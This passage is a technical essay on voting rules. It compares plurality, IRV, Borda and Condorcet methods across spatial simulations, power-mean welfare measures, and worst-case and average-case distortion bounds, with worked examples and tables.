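Both studies based on the Cooperative Election Study place voters on a line, which is probably too simple. Plassmann and Tideman report that in the vast majority of real results they had seen, each of the three candidates came last in some voters' rankings. If voters and candidates were on a line, no voter would rank the middle candidate last. A few confused voters could produce the same pattern, so this rules out only a model in which every voter fits the line. Other evidence suggests more dimensions matter. Green-Armytage and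 colleagues found that the voting rules' efficiency in a German survey matched an eight-dimensional model much better than a one-dimensional one. Alós-Ferrer and Granić, in *Political space representations with approval data* (2015), needed at least four dimensions to represent the German political landscape.

As the number of dimensions increased, plurality came closer to maximin in Pierczyński and Szufa's elections, and IRV came closer to the Condorcet rules in Merrill's. One-dimensional simulations therefore probably overstate how much welfare voters lose under plurality and IRV.

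Simulations with two hostile camps may also exaggerate how divided real voters are. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) compares real and artificial elections by how often voters placed each candidate at each rank, and maps similar elections close together. Real elections rarely fall near the corner of the map that represents complete antagonism, where half the voters have one ranking and the other half have the reverse. This doesn't rule out milder polarisation, such as the clusters in the American surveys.

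The positions of the candidates matter as much as those of the voters. McCune and colleagues choose candidates at random from the electorate, so candidates are as spread out as voters. In Merrill's simulations, IRV did well in this setting and far worse when candidates were more moderate than the voters. If parties tend to nominate people closer to the centre than their own supporters, the survey simulations could understate IRV's losses. When a polarised electorate supplies its own candidates, however, there are few centrists for any rule to elect. With three candidates and ideal voters, Michigan's Condorcet winners were on average 0.158 from the median, compared with 0.125 if voters and candidates were spread evenly over the same line.

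Finally, 8 to 12 candidates is more than most elections have. Szufa and colleagues note that data from real elections often cover only three or four candidates, although 15 or more is not uncommon. McCune and colleagues know of no real single-winner IRV election with five or more viable candidates. IRV usually eliminates a weak fifth candidate first, leaving a contest much like one with four.

The differences between rules are smaller with fewer candidates, as in Merrill's elections. A real election with many candidates won't necessarily show the larger differences, because simulations usually draw every candidate from the same distribution, while in a real election a few well-known candidates may take nearly all the first-choice votes.

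## Whether the ranking survives other measures of welfare

In most of the simulations, Condorcet rules score higher than IRV, and IRV scores higher than plurality. Nearly all of these results use Borda welfare or summed utility, averaged over many elections. The order can change if welfare depends mainly on the worst-off or best-off voter, or if a rule is judged by its worst possible election.

### Borda welfare and near-identical candidates

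Borda's rule scores 100% on Borda welfare by definition, so this measure can't show whether Borda's rule is better than a Condorcet rule. Because a Condorcet winner has majority support in every one-to-one contest, it always scores above a random pick on Borda welfare, but not always on summed utility.

Borda welfare also depends on who else is running. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and candidates A and B are joined by C, who is almost identical to B.

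| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Average distance from voters | 0.260 | 0.290 | 0.294 |
| Borda score per 100 voters, without C | 55 | 45 | – |
| Borda score per 100 voters, with C | 110.5 | 115.5 | 74 |

A has 55% of the first places in both elections and wins under plurality, IRV, maximin and Schulze. Adding C doesn't change any voter's distance from A or B, but it moves A from first to second in Borda welfare. B now has the highest Borda score because 70.5% of voters prefer B to C, while only 55.5% prefer A to C. Pierczyński and Szufa use the same effect in a proof. In their example, two voters disagree about a and b, so the two candidates tie. Adding a copy of b just below b on both ballots makes b the winner under every positional scoring rule except plurality.

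In the simulated elections, crowding of this kind happens only by chance, and on a line its effects roughly average out. If rivals take random positions on a uniform line, a candidate at an average distance D from the voters receives on average a fraction 1 − 1.5D of the possible Borda points. Expected Borda welfare is then a linear rescaling of summed distance.

In a square, the number of candidates closer to a voter than the winner grows roughly with the square of the winner's distance from that voter, and in a cube with the third power. Borda welfare therefore penalises distant winners more heavily as dimensions are added, so the measure is not quite the same across the one-, two- and three-dimensional results.

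The order of the rules doesn't depend on measuring welfare by Borda scores. It was the same in the elections with three candidates on a uniform line and in Merrill's two-dimensional elections, neither of which used them.

### Welfare that isn't a sum

A sum treats a gain to one voter as making up for an equal loss to another. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, study a family of measures that weigh gains and losses differently. If the winner gives voter i the utility uᵢ, the power mean of the n voters' utilities is

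W = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks candidates by the product of the voters' utilities. Very negative values of p leave only the worst-off voter's utility, and very large ones only the best-off voter's. In this example with three voters, the choice of p decides which candidate is better:

| | Utilities | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off | Best-off |
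|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Armstrong and Mattei extend the theorem that a scoring rule maximises expected summed utility to this family, under the same assumptions. For a fixed positive p, the candidate with the highest power mean also has the highest sum of uᵖ, so the best points for a place on the ballot are the expected value of uᵖ for the candidate ranked there. For the product, they are the expected logarithm of that candidate's utility. Except for the average, these points are optimal only in the limit of a very large electorate. The product also has slightly different points that are exactly optimal for any given number of voters.

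With three candidates and utilities uniform between 0 and 1, the best scoring rule gives a second place 2/(p+3) of the points for a first place. This fraction is 2/3 for the product (p = 0), 1/2 for the average (p = 1, Borda's rule) and 2/13 for p = 10. As p grows, the fraction falls towards zero and the rule approaches plurality.

Plurality is also the best scoring rule when welfare is measured by the best-off voter's utility alone, provided the electorate is large and utilities have an upper limit that voters sometimes come close to.

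1. A voter's utility for their first choice is the largest of m independent draws, where m is the number of candidates. If K voters rank a candidate first, the highest utility among them is the largest of mK draws, which rises with K.
2. A voter who ranks the candidate lower can be the best-off only if at least two of that voter's draws are very high. In a large electorate this possibility has almost no effect on the average.
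3. The candidate with the most first places therefore has the highest expected utility for the best-off voter.

The same argument applied to last places shows that anti-plurality is the best scoring rule for the worst-off voter. In a large electorate with three candidates, a second place should therefore count as much as a first place if the aim is to maximize the worst-off voter's welfare, and for nothing if the aim is to maximize the best-off voter's. Apesteguia and colleagues had used 3/4 and 1/4 of a first place as approximations.

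Armstrong and Mattei don't test Condorcet rules, but their theorem makes a comparison possible. The next table gives each rule's gain over a random pick as a share of the best rule's gain, under impartial culture with ten candidates, uniform utilities and very many voters. It uses the same method as the earlier comparison of uniform and exponential utilities.

| Measure | Plurality | Maximin | Borda | Anti-plurality |
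|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off voter | 11% | 48–49% | 52% | 100% |
| Product | 36% | 85–88% | 93% | 76% |
| Average | 52% | 91–94% | 100% | 52% |
| Best-off voter | 100% | 48–49% | 52% | 11% |

Maximin beats plurality on every measure except the best-off voter's utility. By the same calculation, plurality overtakes maximin between p = 5 and p = 6. At p = 5, a voter with a utility of 1 already counts 32 times as much as one with 0.5, and few people would defend a welfare measure that gives the happiest voters so much weight. The best-off voter's expected utility also varies little, rising only from 0.990 to 0.993 when a winner's first places increase from 10 to 15.

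Armstrong and Mattei also ran experiments with 100 voters and 20 candidates, including electorates that break the theorem's assumptions. They searched for the best points with several optimisation methods on 20,000 training elections, then tested the results on 20,000 new ones. When some candidates were better than others on average, the best points stayed fairly close to the theorem's. In Euclidean electorates they usually weren't close, and some had shapes unlike those of any familiar rule. The exception was when voters and candidates were spread uniformly through a cube, where Borda did about as well as the optimised points on every measure tested. This fits the earlier finding that Borda methods do well in spatial electorates, but the search covered only scoring rules, so a Condorcet rule might do better.

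### Worst cases when each voter's utilities sum to one

All these comparisons average over random elections. Distortion instead measures how a rule does in its worst possible election. It is the largest ratio of the best candidate's summed utility to the winner's, over all utilities consistent with the ballots. A distortion of 3 means the winner always has at least a third of the highest summed utility.

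If utilities could take any size, one voter's enormous utility for a losing candidate would make the ratio as large as one liked. Boutilier and colleagues therefore assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, which also gives every voter equal weight. Even then, Condorcet rules can do extremely badly. Consider 99 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | A, W, B, C |
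| 33 | B, W, C, A |
| 33 | C, W, A, B |

W beats each rival by 66 to 33, although nobody ranks W first. If each voter has a utility of 0.99 for their favourite, 0.01 for W and 0 for the others, the summed utilities are 0.99 for W and 32.67 for A, a ratio of 33. The ratio has no upper limit, because W's utility to each voter can approach zero without changing the ballots. Maximin, Schulze, every other Condorcet rule and Borda's rule all elect W, so their distortion is unbounded.

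*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that plurality's distortion is at most m² when there are m candidates and each voter's utilities add up to 1. With n voters, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places. Each of those voters has a utility of at least 1/m for the winner, because a favourite's utility is at least the average. The winner's summed utility is therefore at least n/m². No candidate's summed utility can exceed n, which is m² times that minimum.

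They also show that no deterministic rule can do much better. Suppose m − 2 candidates each get an equal share of the first-place votes, and half the voters rank X second and the other half rank Y second.

- If the rule elects X or Y, each voter may have a utility of 1 for their favourite and 0 for everyone else. The winner then has a summed utility of zero.
- If it elects one of the others, say A, suppose A's supporters rank X second. They may value all m candidates equally, at 1/m each, while the voters who rank Y second value Y at 1/2. A's total is then n/(m(m−2)), and Y's is at least n/4.

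The distortion of any such rule is therefore at least m(m−2)/4, which is 20 with ten candidates. Plurality's distortion is at most 100 with ten candidates. This upper bound grows as m², and no such rule can have one that grows more slowly.

IRV's distortion is also finite, though a similar argument gives a much weaker limit. The eventual winner can at most double their votes in each round, because the eliminated candidate had no more votes than the winner did. The winner therefore starts with at least n/2^(m−1) first-place votes, which limits the distortion to m·2^(m−1), or 5,120 with ten candidates.

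These guarantees are a poor reason to choose plurality. The candidates' total utilities add up to n, so a candidate picked at random has a total utility of n/m on average, which limits the distortion to m. With ten candidates, that limit is 10, a tenth of plurality's. The best rules that use chance have distortion of roughly the square root of m.

### Worst cases when utilities are distances

The ranking of the voting rules changes if voters and candidates are points in a space and welfare is measured by distance. Distortion is then the winner's total distance from the voters divided by the smallest total distance of any candidate, using the arrangement consistent with the ballots that makes this ratio largest. Any space will do if its distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

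No rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without using chance. Suppose A and B are one unit apart, half the voters prefer A and half prefer B, and the rule elects A. If A's supporters are halfway between the two candidates and B's supporters are exactly where B is, A's average distance from the voters is 0.75 and B's is 0.25, a ratio of 3. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) proved that a rule using full rankings can achieve 3.

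A Condorcet winner always achieves it. Let W be the winner, O the best candidate, d the distance between them, and s the share of voters who prefer W to O.

1. A voter who prefers W is at least d/2 from O. Otherwise the triangle inequality would put that voter closer to O than to W. O's average distance is therefore at least sd/2.
2. Electing W instead of O costs the other voters at most d each, so W's average distance exceeds O's by at most (1−s)d.
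3. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + 2(1−s)/s, or 2/s − 1. With s at least a half, that is at most 3.

This bound is the simplest case of a result about chains of one-to-one comparisons in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (Kempe, 2019). A plurality winner has at least 1/m of the first places, so s is at least 1/m and the ratio is at most 2m − 1. The same limit applies to a maximin winner, because its maximin score is at least the plurality winner's share of first places.

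Maximin can come close to this limit. Suppose nine of ten candidates are at the same point and the tenth, W, is one unit away. Of 90 voters, 79 are at the same point as the nine, and 11 are halfway to W and rank W first. All 90 voters are indifferent among the nine, and their ballots happen to form a perfect cycle, so each of the nine has a rival whom 80 voters rank higher. Each of the nine therefore has a maximin score of 10, and W wins with 11. W's total distance from the voters is 84.5, compared with 5.5 for each of the others, a ratio of 15.4. With m candidates and enough voters, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 2m − 3. Plurality also elects W, but IRV and Schulze elect one of the nine.

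The next table compares the two kinds of distortion. "Order" means the rate of growth with m, leaving out constant factors.

| Rule | Utilities sum to one | Utilities are distances |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order m² | order m, at most 2m − 1 |
| Borda | unbounded | 2m − 1 |
| IRV | at most m·2^(m−1) | between order √(log m) and order log m |
| Maximin | unbounded | between 2m − 3 and 2m − 1 |
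| Schulze | unbounded | order √m |
| Copeland | unbounded | 5 |

Anshelevich and colleagues report the distance bounds for IRV and Copeland, and Kempe proved the one for Schulze. When welfare is measured by distance, Schulze has a much better guarantee than maximin if there are many candidates, but IRV's is better than both. Both advantages come from elections without a Condorcet winner, because Schulze and maximin both have a bound of 3 when there is one.

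Rules that use only head-to-head vote counts, as Schulze and maximin do, can't quite match the best rules that use full rankings. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) conjectured that none could guarantee a distortion below 5. Later work disproved this, and in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, Lin and Wang (2026) give a rule that guarantees a distortion of at most 3.83 and prove that no deterministic rule of this kind can guarantee less than 3.18.

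The order of plurality and most Condorcet rules reverses because a candidate's place on the ballot implies different things about utility under the two assumptions. When each voter's utilities sum to one, a first place guarantees the candidate a utility of at least 1/m, where m is the number of candidates, while a second place may be worth nothing. When utilities are distances, any voter who prefers W to O must be at least half as far from O as W is, wherever the two appear on the ballot. A majority over the best candidate is then strong evidence of low total distance, but a plurality winner may be preferred to the best candidate by only 1/m of the voters.

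Distortion can also measure how many voters find the winner acceptable. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (2019) compares the winner with the candidate acceptable to the most voters. Of the ranked rules the paper covers, Schulze and Ranked Pairs, a related Condorcet rule, have the best guarantee. Copeland has the worst possible value, although its guarantee is good when distortion is measured by distances. IRV does worse than plurality.

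### Voters who choose with some randomness

Many of the worst elections depend on voters reliably ranking one candidate above another when they barely care which is better. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, replace this assumption with the Plackett–Luce model, in which small differences in utility have only a small effect on the ballot. Utilities are between 0 and 1. A voter with utilities u for A and v for B ranks A higher with probability

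1 / (1 + e^(−β(u−v))),

where β measures how closely ballots follow utilities. With β = 3, a voter ranks A above B 95% of the time if the gap in utility is 1, but only 51% of the time if it is 0.01.

This removes the problem with W in the 99-voter example. In a large electorate with the same proportions and β = 3, A's supporters nearly always rank A above W. The other two thirds are almost indifferent between A and W, so they split nearly evenly. A beats W by about 64% to 36%, so W is no longer the Condorcet winner.

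Alipour and Goyal prove that in very large electorates, the distortion of Copeland and Borda is at most

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many candidates there are. Plurality's distortion is at least about half the smaller of e^β and m, minus 1. With β = 3 and ten candidates, the limit for Copeland and Borda is 3.3 and plurality's distortion is at least 4. With β = 5, the limit rises to 5.1 and plurality's lower bound is still 4, so the theorem no longer establishes which is better. The proven advantage over plurality is clear only when there are many candidates or ballots are fairly noisy.

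Alipour and Goyal don't give limits for maximin or Schulze. But both rules elect the same candidate as Copeland whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so Copeland's limit also applies to them in large electorates with a Condorcet winner.

Randomness in how voters choose also changes the results for distances. In the classical model, electing the first choice of a randomly chosen voter has a distortion of about 3, better than Copeland's 5. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) finds that Copeland does better when voters choose with some randomness.

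### Why worst-case and average results can both be right

A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every electorate consistent with the ballots, including ones that almost never arise. When voters are spread uniformly along a line of length 1 and many candidates are placed at random, the plurality winner is on average 1/3 from the voters, and the best candidate is about 1/4 from them. The ratio of these averages approaches 4/3 as candidates are added, while plurality's worst-case distortion grows without limit. Maximin's worst-case distortion also grows without limit, but in these elections it always elects the best candidate if there are very many voters.

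Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, study the average version of distortion. They divide the best candidate's expected summed utility by the winner's, assuming all utilities are independent draws from one distribution. This ratio never exceeds the worst-case distortion. With uniform utilities it is at most 2, even for a random pick. For the impartial-culture elections with 101 voters and ten candidates, the ratio is about 1.09 for a random pick, 1.04 for plurality and 1.01 for maximin. These ratios are close together because they include the baseline that welfare efficiency removes.

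But the rules can do badly even on average. Caragiannis and Fehrs also consider voters whose utility for each candidate is nearly always 0 and very occasionally 1. In a typical election, at most a few of these voters care about any candidate, and the rest rank the candidates at random. The ballots then contain almost no information about welfare, and every voting rule has an average distortion of order m. Plurality, maximin and Schulze can do little better than picking a candidate at random, even though the rankings follow the same impartial culture as in the simulations where maximin achieves over 90% of the possible gain.

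The worst case is most useful when nobody knows which distribution to average over. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) defends distance-based distortion on these grounds. Its claim is mainly that a rule with a good guarantee in every space is unlikely to behave unreasonably, and less that a particular space describes real voters. By that standard, maximin's weakness is a reason for caution in elections with many similar candidates and no Condorcet winner. The weakness matters little in the simulated Euclidean elections, nearly all of which had a Condorcet winner.
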